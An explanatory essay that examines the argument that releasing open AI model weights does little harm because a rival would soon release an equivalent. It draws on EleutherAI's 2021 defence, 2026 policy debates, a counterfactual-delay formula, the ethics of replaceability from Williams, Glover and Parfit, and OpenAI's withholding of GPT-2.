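# The argument that someone else would have released an AI model anyway

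## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

The inevitability argument is a defence of publishing powerful AI models for anyone to download. Its proponents say that a release does little harm because another developer would soon have released an equivalent model. The argument has mostly been made about language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. It goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI (later the maker of ChatGPT) held back the largest version of its model GPT-2 and outsiders began trying to replicate it. Volunteer groups and companies have since used the argument to justify particular releases, and by 2026 it was also a common objection to laws that would restrict such releases.

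### Weights, servers and papers

A language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a 2020 paper, has 175 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. They can also train it further to change its behavior, without the developer's permission or knowledge.

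Many commercial models stay on their developers' servers. A customer sends text through an interface called an API and gets text back, and the company can log requests, refuse them, fix faults and close accounts. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online and gives up all those controls. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats the release of weights as the critical boundary on a spectrum that runs from purely internal use to publishing weights, data and code together.

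A paper describes, in more or less detail, how a developer built a model, but a reader who wants the model itself must still replicate it, which means training a new one from scratch to match it. That takes money, chips and skill. OpenAI made the general method behind GPT-3 public in a paper, offered access to the model through an API and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence, but kept the weights, as VentureBeat reported in January 2021.

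"Open-weight" also means less than "open source". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code. Most well-known open models don't qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has released them. Weights usually fit into less than 256 gigabytes, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), and people can pass the files on easily and without trace. Meta gave the weights of its model LLaMA only to researchers it had approved case by case, but someone leaked them a week later, and they have been on the public internet ever since. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that a developer cannot roll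 back every copy or make sure that every copy receives safety updates. Users can also readily remove a model's safeguards, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that misuse of an open model is hard to monitor. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July that supports open release, accepts that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Because a developer that waits can still release its model later, wrongly accepting the inevitability argument is worse than wrongly rejecting it for a few weeks.

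### The argument in premises

Its users seldom write the argument out in full. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. Other developers can build an equivalent model.
2. At least one of them will release the weights of its equivalent.
3. That release will come soon.
4. Therefore this release adds little harm to what would have happened anyway.
5. Therefore this release is acceptable.

An equivalent model is one that matches the original on the capabilities that matter for the harm or benefit in question. If the worry is malware, a model that writes worse poetry but gives the same help to a malware author is equivalent. "Soon" refers to the counterfactual delay, which is how much later an equivalent would have become openly available if this developer had not released its model. Once a model is out, one can only estimate this delay, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the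 release. The last step, from "little harm" to "acceptable", requires either some benefit to weigh against the harm or a view that small additions to a harm do not count.

The step most often missing from the argument is the one from "can build" to "will release". Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* counts half a dozen or so organisations that announced models at least as big as GPT-3 during 2021. Yet in 2022 the volunteer group EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. (Parameter counts measure size, and for practical purposes a model's parameters are its weights.) *EleutherAI*, by Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), records that this was the largest publicly available English language model of any type when it was released. Several organisations could evidently build a model of GPT-3's size, then, before any had made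 an English one publicly available.

Who releases a model can also depend on particular business arrangements. Google was not publicly replicating GPT-3 and showed no sign of releasing such a model, but Import AI (2021) pointed out that Google was supplying EleutherAI with computing time worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a month to build one. EleutherAI estimated that training on Google's chips alone would take more than two years. The project went ahead at full scale only after CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner with a cloud business, offered its hardware in return for an open model that its customers could use. If CoreWeave had seen no business in it, the volunteers would have appeared just as capable of replicating GPT-3 but would have taken much longer.

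Doubts that someone else will release a model have grown with the cost of training, even among supporters of open models. *Open Weight Durability* (2026), an essay by one such enthusiast, states that "open weight models are not an inevitability". It argues that releases almost certainly do not pay for themselves and depend on temporary conditions, namely overinvestment in AI, the prestige of openness, lax regulation, and the lead that OpenAI and Anthropic hold over everyone else. A developer that is behind, it argues, has little to lose by giving its model away. It cites Meta, which promoted open weights when it was behind and pulled back when it seemed to be ahead, and predicts that a Chinese laboratory which overtook Claude or GPT would stop releasing too. The essay infers these motives from outside, and Meta may have had other reasons. But *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*,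 from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, also predicts financial trouble for Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, three Chinese start-ups that train open models, if they keep to their present strategy.

The opposing case is that many firms gain from open models whoever is ahead. *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, a blog post of July 2026, lists chip makers such as Nvidia, which sell hardware whichever model runs on it; start-ups that sell services around a free model; business customers who want something cheaper; and large companies that want to undercut a rival's product. Only one of them has to release a model for the argument to hold. This strengthens the argument, but less than the length of the list suggests, because a fall in investment or a change in the law could stop many of these firms at once.

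### Four versions

People who say that someone else would have released the model anyway may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

Sometimes the claim is that an equivalent model is already out. This version needs no forecast, since anyone can download the existing model and compare. Assessors use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds relative to existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. The argument depends on whether the two models match on the dangerous capability and whether the chosen alternative is also open, since a closed model behind an API is a poor substitute for weights that people can download.

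People who make the argument may also mean that an equivalent model will be released soon. This is a forecast about other people's plans, and even if it is correct, the first release will be the only one for some months, which may matter. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos in April 2026, with strong abilities in cybersecurity, critics of open release feared that digital infrastructure would not be ready in time for an open-weight version. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* rejects that alarm as a basis for policy. But the critics of open release, like people who make the inevitability argument, took it for granted that an open equivalent would arrive, and they concluded from this that every month of delay was valuable.

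A looser claim is that an equivalent model will come eventually. *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* says "It's coming" and appeals to the history of encryption. The American government opened a criminal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, who had created the encryption program PGP in 1991, and allowed Netscape to export only a weakened version of its encryption, SSL. Strong encryption spread around the world regardless, many Americans ended up with the weak version because it was easier to get, and the government eventually relaxed the controls. This history shows how badly export controls on software can fail, but it is less clear that it applies to frontier models, because one programmer could write PGP, whereas training a leading model takes a great deal of capital. "Eventually" also sets no limit on the delay. If the equivalent is ten years away, the release brings the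 harm forward by ten years.

The last version, "better us than them", differs from the other three in holding that the release changes a good deal, and for the better, because the world will use somebody's open model and it matters whose. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, argue that limits on American open models would push the rest of the world to adopt China's. The signatories of the industry letter similarly warn that premature restrictions would "drive innovation overseas". A developer who says both that its release makes no difference and that it keeps a rival's model from spreading has to explain how both can be true. It also has to show that its model would displace the rival's, since otherwise the world gets two open models where it would have had one. Finally, it has to say what "better" means. If the word refers to built-in safeguards, the benefit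 is small, because users can readily remove them. Lambert and Xu are concerned with which country's technology the world comes to rely on, and that advantage remains even if someone alters the weights.

### EleutherAI's essay of 2021

The fullest early statement of the argument came from EleutherAI, which formed online in July 2020 to produce a public replication of GPT-3. Its first members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, summarised the argument in an interview that VentureBeat published in January 2021. Leahy said the spread of GPT-3-type models was "part of an inevitable trend" towards cheap and convincing digital content, and that this trend would not be "meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not". Leahy also said that somebody who wanted to spread extremist views would find it cheaper and easier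 to hire a troll farm. But Leahy did not think everyone could keep up for ever, because sufficiently large models would be out of reach for smaller actors.

By mid-2021 EleutherAI had released GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and faced complaints about misuse. InfoQ (2021) reported that Leahy answered them with a justification on the group's blog. That essay, *Why release a large language model?*, gives three reasons, and the second is the inevitability argument. EleutherAI claims that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened the moment OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model is to build: "The only secret was that it was possible." EleutherAI argues that if models keep improving as developers make them larger, anyone with enough money can follow. It says OpenAI itself expected a lead of about six months at best over replications. It also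 argues that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could, and it lists six large models by other developers to show that many already had. EleutherAI expects the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage, and therefore considers it "futile" to try to keep the technology from them.

The 99% figure is a judgement, and EleutherAI offers no calculation to support it. The remark about volunteers was also somewhat premature, since GPT-J had about a thirtieth of GPT-3's parameters. EleutherAI's reasoning does not quite fit the premises above, because it claims that the people to worry about would have *built* a GPT-3 for themselves, rather than that someone else would have *released* one. If that is right, the missing step from "can build" to "will release" does not matter, because the dangerous actors did not need a release.

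The essay's argument requires the most dangerous actors to be mostly well funded. That is plausible for propaganda, because a government that wants to flood the internet with text can pay for a model or a troll farm. It is much less plausible for the case in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where a model with expert knowledge of viruses lets inexpert rogue actors engineer a biological weapon. Such people could not train the model themselves, so a release would give them the expertise they lack. The argument was therefore reasonable for the text generators of 2021, but it does not automatically extend to more capable models.

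EleutherAI said it would not release the weights of "a truly unprecedentedly large model", say one with a quadrillion parameters (more than 5,000 times GPT-3's count), because nobody could tell in advance what it would be able to do. This limit is consistent with the rest of the essay, which defends releasing a model similar to ones that already exist. GPT-3 had existed for a year without catastrophe and others were building models like it, but a model far beyond any existing one would have no equivalent and no record of harmless use. EleutherAI still held this view in 2022, when Phang and colleagues listed "Not Everything Should Be Public" among the drawbacks of working openly.

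The essay's other two reasons depend less on inevitability. EleutherAI's first reason, safety research, doesn't depend on it at all. To study how a model works inside, researchers need the weights, and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models, which researchers with little money cannot train. This reason would be stronger if no one else were going to release a model, because another open model coming soon would serve the same researchers nearly as well. The remaining reason is that delay does not protect public debate against machine-made text. EleutherAI calls relying on delay security through obscurity, compares language models to Photoshop, which nobody thought of banning, and wants researchers to study the attacks and develop countermeasures. This reason is partly about what works as a defence, but it also relies on inevitability, since the essay repeats here that keeping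 the technology from select actors is infeasible.

Other advocates also give reasons for release that don't depend on whether someone else would release an equivalent model. Lambert's lecture lists scientific progress, freedom, commercial interest and preventing the concentration of power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people can run open models on their own devices, which keeps sensitive data private. Reasons like these may justify a release, but a developer relying on them has to weigh them against all the harm the release would do, without subtracting harm that would have happened anyway.

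### The argument in 2026

Five years later much of the argument was addressed to governments, as in Krikorian's *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026). Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, is replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned the American Congress in 2023 that once weights are public, no one can monitor abuse or revoke access. Krikorian answers that the power to revoke access comes from the API contract, not the model. The contract binds only a laboratory's own customers, and the people Amodei fears "were never customers". Krikorian also argues that "there's no single kill switch to throw", because the developers shipping open weights near the frontier, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot, are mostly outside Washington's reach. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion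 parameters, sixteen times as many as GPT-3. Two million open models are already on Hugging Face, the site where developers share them, and many run on a laptop.

This is a decisive argument against trying to recall the models already in circulation, but a weaker one for releasing more. The case for another release depends on whether any of the two million existing models matches the new one on a dangerous capability. Most of them are irrelevant to that question, and a model that runs on a laptop probably does not match it. The remark about customers assumes part of what it is meant to prove, because people who intend harm can do without an account at a closed laboratory only if an open model or some other tool works equally well for them.

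Krikorian's argument also changes who "someone else" is. For a company deciding about its own model, someone else is every other developer in the world. For the American government, which can bind all the companies under its jurisdiction at once, it is only the developers abroad. An American company may therefore be right that its American rivals would release a model if it did not, even though Congress could stop all of them together. Krikorian bases the case on the foreign laboratories, which make a national restriction look pointless. According to Mozilla's report, Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it. The American government's limited reach affects what a law can achieve, but it does not settle whether Moonshot, which had its own choice to make, was right to publish Kimi K3.

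## If someone else would have released it, does the first release still matter?

Suppose another laboratory really would have published an equivalent of Kimi K3 if Moonshot had not. Moonshot's release still made such a model available earlier, and any harm people do with the weights before the other laboratory would have published is harm the release added. A developer can therefore be right about its rivals and still bear some responsibility, and how much depends largely on how long that period would have lasted. Forecasts about rivals also cannot settle whether someone else's readiness to do a harmful thing excuses the person who does it, a moral question philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

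### How much harm a delay avoids

Let T be the counterfactual delay in months. Nobody knows T in advance, so the developer has to work with probabilities: P(T > t) is the probability that there is still no equivalent after t months. Let h(t) be the harm rate, meaning the harm per month that people do, t months from now, because a model of this kind is openly available. A release today starts that harm today, whereas withholding starts it at T. Any future month is free of the harm only if no equivalent has come out by then. To get the expected harm avoided, one multiplies the harm rate in each month by the probability that there is still no equivalent, and adds up the results:

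expected harm avoided = ∫₀^∞ h(t) × P(T > t) dt

If the harm rate is the same every month, this equals h multiplied by the expected delay, which is the average value of T. With five serious frauds a month and an expected delay of ten months, withholding the model prevents fifty frauds.

The expected delay from withholding a model can be much longer than the most likely delay. If a developer sees a 90% chance that an equivalent will appear in 6 months and a 10% chance that none will appear for 60 months, the expected delay is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 60 = 11.4 months. The prediction "someone will do this in six months" would probably be right, but the expected delay is nearly twice that long, and more than half of it comes from the unlikely case. Changing the likely wait from six months to four shortens the expected delay by 1.8 months, while lowering the chance of the long wait from 10% to 5% shortens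 it by 2.7. The chance of a long wait may therefore matter more than whether rivals are four or six months behind.

A long wait is plausible, since EleutherAI's attempt to replicate GPT-3 depended heavily on one cloud company's offer of hardware. The gaps between past models and their open equivalents help estimate the wait, but they are less useful for judging the rare case in which nobody else releases an equivalent.

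However, the harm from one generation of models may fade, so later months may count for less. If attackers would have moved on to something better after two years, only the first 24 months matter. In the example, there is certainly no equivalent for 6 of those months and a 10% chance of none for the other 18, which comes to 7.8 months' worth of harm. That is well below 11.4 but still above 6.

### What people do with the time

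People can often use a delay to reduce the harm that follows it, which the calculation so far leaves out. Suppose that a model is good at finding flaws in software, that an open release would cause 10 units of harm a month, and that its developer withholds it for six months while letting the maintainers of widely used programs work with it privately. They repair enough flaws that when an equivalent model is released, it causes only 6 units a month for the next two years. The delay avoids 60 units of harm while it lasts and another 96 afterwards. The total is more than two and a half times what the simple formula gives, because the formula counts only harm that would have occurred before T. Critics of open release had roughly this benefit in mind when they worried about an open-weight counterpart to Claude Mythos. If nobody repairs the flaws during the six months, however, the delay avoids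 only the first 60 units.

In other cases, people can learn to cope with a technology only by living with it. Suppose any open release of a convincing voice-cloning model sets off about a year of fraud, until banks and families stop trusting voices on the telephone. Withholding the model then postpones that year of fraud without shortening it. The harm rate here depends on how long the model has been out, but the formula assumes it depends on the date, so it overstates the value of delay. EleutherAI's complaint that delay was security through obscurity fits this pattern fairly well, at least for machine-made text.

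A delay also has almost no value if an open equivalent already exists, since T is then zero, or if the people who would do the harm can already get what they need elsewhere, since h is then close to zero. Otherwise, even a short delay can matter. If a release would cause a hundred deaths a month, delaying it by two weeks would prevent about fifty, so the first release matters even if someone else would have released the model a fortnight later.

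### The benefits shrink as well

Everything said about harm applies to benefits. Let b(t) be the monthly benefit of having the model openly available: the research it allows, the businesses it supports, the people who can keep their data on their own machines. If an equivalent is coming anyway, those people will soon have the equivalent. The release adds only the benefit that falls before T, and its net effect is

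∫₀^∞ [b(t) − h(t)] × P(T > t) dt

With constant rates, the net effect is (b − h) times the expected delay, where b is the monthly benefit and h the monthly harm. A delay cannot be negative, so whether the release does good or harm depends only on whether b is larger than h. Say the harm is 10 units a month and the benefit is 6. The release then does 45.6 units of net damage if the expected delay is 11.4 months, and 4 units if it is one month. If the benefit is 14 units a month, these losses become gains of the same size. When harm and benefit are equally replaceable, inevitability makes the decision less important but cannot turn a harmful release into a good one. A developer is using two different baselines if it subtracts the harm that would have happened anyway but counts in full the benefit to researchers who would have had a rival's model by the summer.

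The same discount appears in the ethics of careers. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, describes a charity worker, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week. Jobs like hers are competitive, and the next applicant would have saved nine. By this count, Sophie makes a difference of one life a week.

There is an exception when the harm starts later than the benefit. Suppose a model brings 10 units of benefit a month from the start and does no harm for a year, after which hardware that criminals can afford goes on sale and the model does 20 units of harm a month. If an equivalent model is six months away, releasing now adds 60 units of benefit and no harm. If the equivalent is 60 months away, releasing now adds 600 units of benefit and 960 of harm. In this example, the release can be justified by the fact that someone else would soon have released an equivalent.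 But this works only if the date when the harm starts doesn't depend on the release. If the harm is delayed because criminals need a year of practice with the model, an earlier release lets them start practicing earlier, and the exception doesn't apply.

### What upsets the balance

The most common reason for thinking that harm and benefit are not equally replaceable is that this developer's version is safer. Suppose that a rival's model would do 12 units of harm a month and this developer's does 10. Releasing six months before the rival adds 60 units of harm, then saves 2 units a month. Offsetting the added harm therefore takes thirty months, even if everyone who would have used the rival's model uses the safer one instead. Careful users might do so, but somebody who wants help with a crime has no reason to, so the safer model displaces the dangerous one least among the people most likely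 to do harm.

Closed access, by contrast, weakens the case for release. A developer that withholds the weights can still sell the model through an API or lend it to defenders, which provides much of the benefit without a release. If open availability would bring 14 units of benefit a month and an API brings 9 of them, the release adds only 5, which no longer outweighs the 10 units of harm. Some benefits, such as research on the weights themselves, are hard to provide this way.

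Being first also brings the developer attention, recruits, customers, and a community that builds on its model rather than someone else's. For society, much of this is a transfer, since a rival would get these benefits if the developer waited. The developer would lose them, however, and its loss can be largest when the rival is closest. A laboratory that expects to be overtaken next week therefore has a strong motive to hurry, and it can also say, correctly, that hurrying does little harm. But that estimate of "next week" usually comes from the laboratory itself, which has an interest in the answer, so it deserves the same scrutiny as the laboratory's forecast of its own profits.

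### The case for the excuse

The best-known case of a replaceable wrongdoer comes from Bernard Williams's half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry but can't find work. His health is poor, his wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that if George refuses, the laboratory will still exist and the job will go to a contemporary who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with greater zeal.

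A utilitarian judges an act by how much well-being results from it, and would tell George to take the job because his family gains and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams thinks a utilitarian must find this answer obvious, and he sees that as a sign that something has gone wrong.

But *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) supports this answer by showing why one should often count only the difference an act makes. Suppose rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and ten other people elsewhere will die unless you go to them. You should go to the ten, because the miners will be saved without you. Parfit concludes that an act benefits people only if they would have been worse off without it, and harms them only if they would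 have been better off without it. Anyone who accepts this about rescues needs a reason to reject it about harm.

MacAskill applies the idea to an engineer who considers working for a petrochemical company in order to give the salary away. Someone else would otherwise take the job. If the engineer causes no more carbon dioxide emissions than the replacement would have, nobody is worse off, and if the engineer causes slightly less, even the supposed victims benefit. But MacAskill does not extend the argument to "reprehensible" careers, such as hit man or concentration camp guard, partly because a morally sensitive person could hardly bear the work and would discredit philanthropy by doing it. MacAskill also thinks there are strong reasons against such careers that do not depend on their results.

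If George takes the only post at the laboratory, the zealot cannot have it, but a developer that releases a model leaves its rival free to release one too. The cases of George and the engineer therefore support a release only if it would displace the rival's model.

### Glover's answer from side effects

Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, using the examples of a scientist who works on chemical weapons and Britain's arms sales to South Africa under apartheid. In both cases, the defence is that if we don't do it, someone else will. Glover points out that if this defence is good, it is hard to think of a wicked act it would not excuse, because somebody is always willing to work as a contract killer or a torturer.

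Glover, who is broadly sympathetic to judging acts by results, rejects the reply that George should ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The answer depends on how one describes "the same". If it means "taking a weapons job that another qualified person would otherwise take", then everyone doing it would change nothing, and the test gives George no reason to refuse the job. With a cruder description, the test forbids people to take account of what others will actually do, which can be disastrous. For example, a country that disarms because it would be best if all countries disarmed may be destroyed.

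Glover answers that "someone else will do it" describes only the most direct effect of the choice. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can look for more useful work, which the other applicants may not plan to do. Refusing on principle also has some influence on colleagues, unlike failing to get the job, and it lets the scientist campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job planning to work as slowly as possible has to pretend for years, which makes them somewhat less honest in the rest of their life.

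All of this applies to AI developers, some of it with more force. Their engineers could be working on something else. A laboratory that has just published a dangerous model is poorly placed to argue for rules against publishing such models. Williams notes that George is too obscure to set a precedent, but a leading laboratory is not, so its choice may change what other laboratories do and therefore how long T is.

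Glover concedes that side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing the job. For a scientist with no influence, a large family and no prospect of other work, accepting it might have the best results overall. A small group of volunteers with a slightly improved copy of a common model might be in the same position.

People sometimes make the weaker excuse that one more release makes hardly any difference. Glover answers this with a story in which a hundred armed bandits descend on a village where a hundred people are having lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits feel some remorse, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit goes home satisfied that he has hurt no one, but the villagers have gone hungry again. Glover infers that where harm is a matter of degree, a person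 who contributes a hundredth of it has done a hundredth of the harm, even if no victim could detect that part. By the same reasoning, a model that makes fraud slightly easier for millions of people has done harm, even though each individual effect is small.

### Integrity

Williams objects to how the utilitarian reaches the answer, whatever the answer is. If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. Williams calls this negative responsibility. It excludes the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own acts. George has built part of his life around his opposition to chemical weapons, and a utilitarian asks him to drop it as soon as another man's ambitions mean that dropping it would lead to a better outcome. Williams thinks that someone who could treat such convictions as just one more thing to weigh would have lost his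 integrity in the most literal sense.

In Williams's second case, Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams thinks the right choice isn't obvious. But if Jim refuses and the captain says that Jim left him no alternative, the captain is lying, because Jim's refusal doesn't make the captain and Pedro carry out their own plans. Likewise, a developer that holds back a model doesn't make its rival release one, since the rival makes that decision itself and is responsible for it.

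The usual objection is that Jim would be squeamish to refuse, because he would avoid killing anyone himself while other people died as a result. Williams replies that this begs the question. Jim's horror at shooting a captive expresses his belief that it would be wrong, and only someone who is already a utilitarian would treat that horror as a mere discomfort to weigh against nineteen lives.

Glover is not persuaded. People often overrule moral feelings without breaking down. Someone may feel revulsion at experiments on animals, think about what medicine has gained from them, and decide that the first reaction was too strong. An atheist raised in a religion may feel guilty about lying in bed on Sunday, and is right to ignore the guilt. Glover also suspects that people confuse judging an act with judging a character. If Jim says he can't bring himself to shoot, he has an admirable trait that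 is too strong in this case. If he says that he has read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and must preserve his integrity even though nineteen people he could have saved will die, he is thinking too much about himself.

Philosophers have mostly not gone back to utilitarianism as a result. Venkatesh's thesis *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons* defends the theory but acknowledges that philosophers widely reject it, largely because of several influential objections. The thesis addresses three of these, all from Williams. For AI releases, the integrity objection is probably most useful to individuals. A company doesn't have convictions in the way George does, but an engineer who joined a laboratory because it promised caution does. The fact that a competitor will publish the model anyway is not enough to show that this engineer would be foolish to refuse to take part.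 However, the integrity objection is not enough to show that the release is wrong.

### Complicity

People who download an open model cause most of the harm from it. The developer supplies the means, so it looks more like someone who sold a killer a gun than like the killer. Can a supplier be an accomplice if another shop would have sold the same gun?

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and causality*, starts from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a courageous person may have to let a lie come into the world but need not let it come through him. Gardner sums up this attitude as "One's own hands must remain clean even as the world falls" and is puzzled by how a wrong could come through someone who did not contribute to it. Gardner holds that complicity always requires a causal contribution. The wrongdoer makes a difference directly, and an accomplice makes a difference through the wrongdoer's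 act. Other legal theorists disagree and hold that someone can be complicit in a wrong that would have happened anyway.

Gardner's view seems at first to help the developer, who will say that it contributed nothing because a rival's weights would have served the criminal equally well. But the criminal used this developer's weights, and whether that counts as a contribution depends on what a cause is. Parfit's draft paper *What We Together Do* (1988) notes that some writers hold that a cause must be necessary for its effect, while others require only that it was sufficient and actually operated. If a gun shop sells a murderer a gun that the shop across the road would otherwise have sold him, the first shop contributes to the murder on the second account but not on the first. Parfit thinks this dispute doesn't matter morally, because what matters is whether the victim is worse off. That will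 satisfy only people who already care about nothing but results.

Gardner gives a more practical reason for attending to one's own conduct, which even a strict utilitarian can accept. People are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. A developer has complete control over its own release but can only guess about everyone else's.

### Harm that several people do together

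In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If an act could be wrong only because of the difference it makes by itself, neither shooter would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes nobody worse off by itself. Together, the two killers made a great difference, because the man would have lived if neither had fired.

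Applied to AI, Parfit's 1984 view counts the harm that the delay formula leaves out. Suppose one laboratory publishes a model in January and another publishes an equivalent in July. The formula counts the harm between January and July, which is due to the first laboratory alone. After July, each laboratory can say that its own model no longer makes a difference because the other's is available. On Parfit's view, they are jointly responsible for that later harm, and neither is excused by the other's release. The view fits less well if the second laboratory drops its plans because the first has already published. Then only one of them has acted, as in George's case, and it is harder to say who the other member of the group is.

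Not everyone who adds a redundant cause belongs to the group. Parfit imagines that X has tricked someone into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. If Y then shoots him out of malice, X and Y have killed him together. But if Y can save a third person's life only by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man at once and without pain, then Y acts rightly in doing it, and X alone is the murderer. Parfit distinguishes the cases by finding the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. When Y is malicious, that group is X and Y, since Y would have killed the man even without the poison, but when Y is saving a life, it is just X, since without the poison Y would not have killed him.

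It is therefore fair to ask a developer that publishes second whether it would have published if the first had not. If it releases a useful model only because an equivalent is already public and can't be recalled, it resembles the Y who saves a life. If it would have published anyway, it shares responsibility with the first developer, and they cannot each use the other as an excuse.

Four years later Parfit withdrew the appeal to what people do together, writing "I now believe that the mistake was mine". In his 1988 draft he holds that it is enough to ask whether each person's own act was wrong, provided we judge people by what they had reason to believe. If the two killers did not know about each other, each had every reason to think he was ending a life, and each is to blame for that. So a developer that published recklessly cannot excuse itself by discovering afterwards that a rival had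 been about to do the same. If the killers agreed on a plan, each did wrong in agreeing, because the agreement made the other more likely to shoot. If they had no agreement but each expected the other to shoot, each should still have held his fire as long as there was the slightest chance that the other would too, because holding back could do no harm and might have saved a life.

The retreat weakens the case against the excuse less than one might expect. Parfit's "slightest chance" that the others hold back is the unlikely 60-month case in the delay formula, and it can account for most of the expected delay. Holding back a model usually deprives people of its use for a time, so a developer has to weigh that loss against the chance that nobody else will publish. In his book, Parfit warns against treating small chances as zero when the stakes are large. A nuclear engineer who ignored every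 one-in-a-million risk of killing a million people would be acting wrongly, and with enough reactors there would soon be a catastrophe. If an open model could contribute to a disaster that kills a million people, a one-in-a-thousand chance that restraint prevents it altogether is worth a thousand lives on average. Nobody can estimate such a chance with much confidence, but saying "someone would have done it anyway" treats it as zero.

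The excuse seems sound only in the rare case where the developer has good reason to be certain that an equivalent will arrive at once, and where side effects and joint responsibility count for little. But Glover worries about admitting even this exception, because if people generally believed that they could do harmful things whenever someone else would, they would apply the belief badly and in their own favour. In Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the paper, the danger is that people would "rationalize all sorts of terrible behavior with specious arguments". Glover accepts that a consequentialist might sometimes have to keep a sound conclusion quiet for this reason, but does not think this makes the conclusion false.

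The careers charity 80,000 Hours had told readers that their direct impact in a job was typically close to zero, because somebody else would have filled the post, and had used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful work. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), the charity admitted that people had been misusing the idea, that it had been too slow to correct them after noticing, and that it might have done better not to draw attention to replaceability at all.

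## What happened when OpenAI held back GPT-2?

In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, a model it knew others could copy. This became a rough test of the inevitability argument, because over the next nine months students, academics and companies had to decide whether to release a similar model. The episode is unusually well documented because Shevlane, for an Oxford doctoral thesis called *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, interviewed many of these people about their reasons. Some of them appear under pseudonyms.

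### A delay that OpenAI expected to be short

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its previous model. When OpenAI gave GPT-2 two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a fairly convincing news report that quoted an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. OpenAI released the weights of a smaller version with 117 million parameters, but kept back the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was worried about misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam.

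OpenAI acknowledged in the same announcement that some researchers could reproduce its results and publish them. It hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first, and to give the AI community "more time" to discuss what such models might do. OpenAI accepted that someone would probably release an equivalent model, but thought the delay was still worthwhile.

OpenAI also hurried its announcement because it believed others were close behind, though it still withheld the weights. In January, Google researchers had published a blog post about a related design and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that this made the staff want to speak first, because they assumed Google would release such a model in the usual way. They also wanted to set a precedent. They thought that if researchers did not start changing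 their publishing habits over a fairly harmless model, they would not be ready when a dangerous one arrived.

Some researchers called this a sensible precaution and others a publicity stunt (MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* what a copy would cost. Training it in a month would take about 80 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most developers train their models, and renting them would cost about $50,000. Trial and error might double that. Howard expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months and welcomed the breathing space. But a foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily find $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not. Howard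 ended up undecided about whether OpenAI was right to hold the model back.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, but predicted that a copy would probably be online within a few months. Zelikman thought that even a short delay would give lawmakers some chance to respond, and that researchers should practise making such decisions on a model whose release would not be catastrophic.

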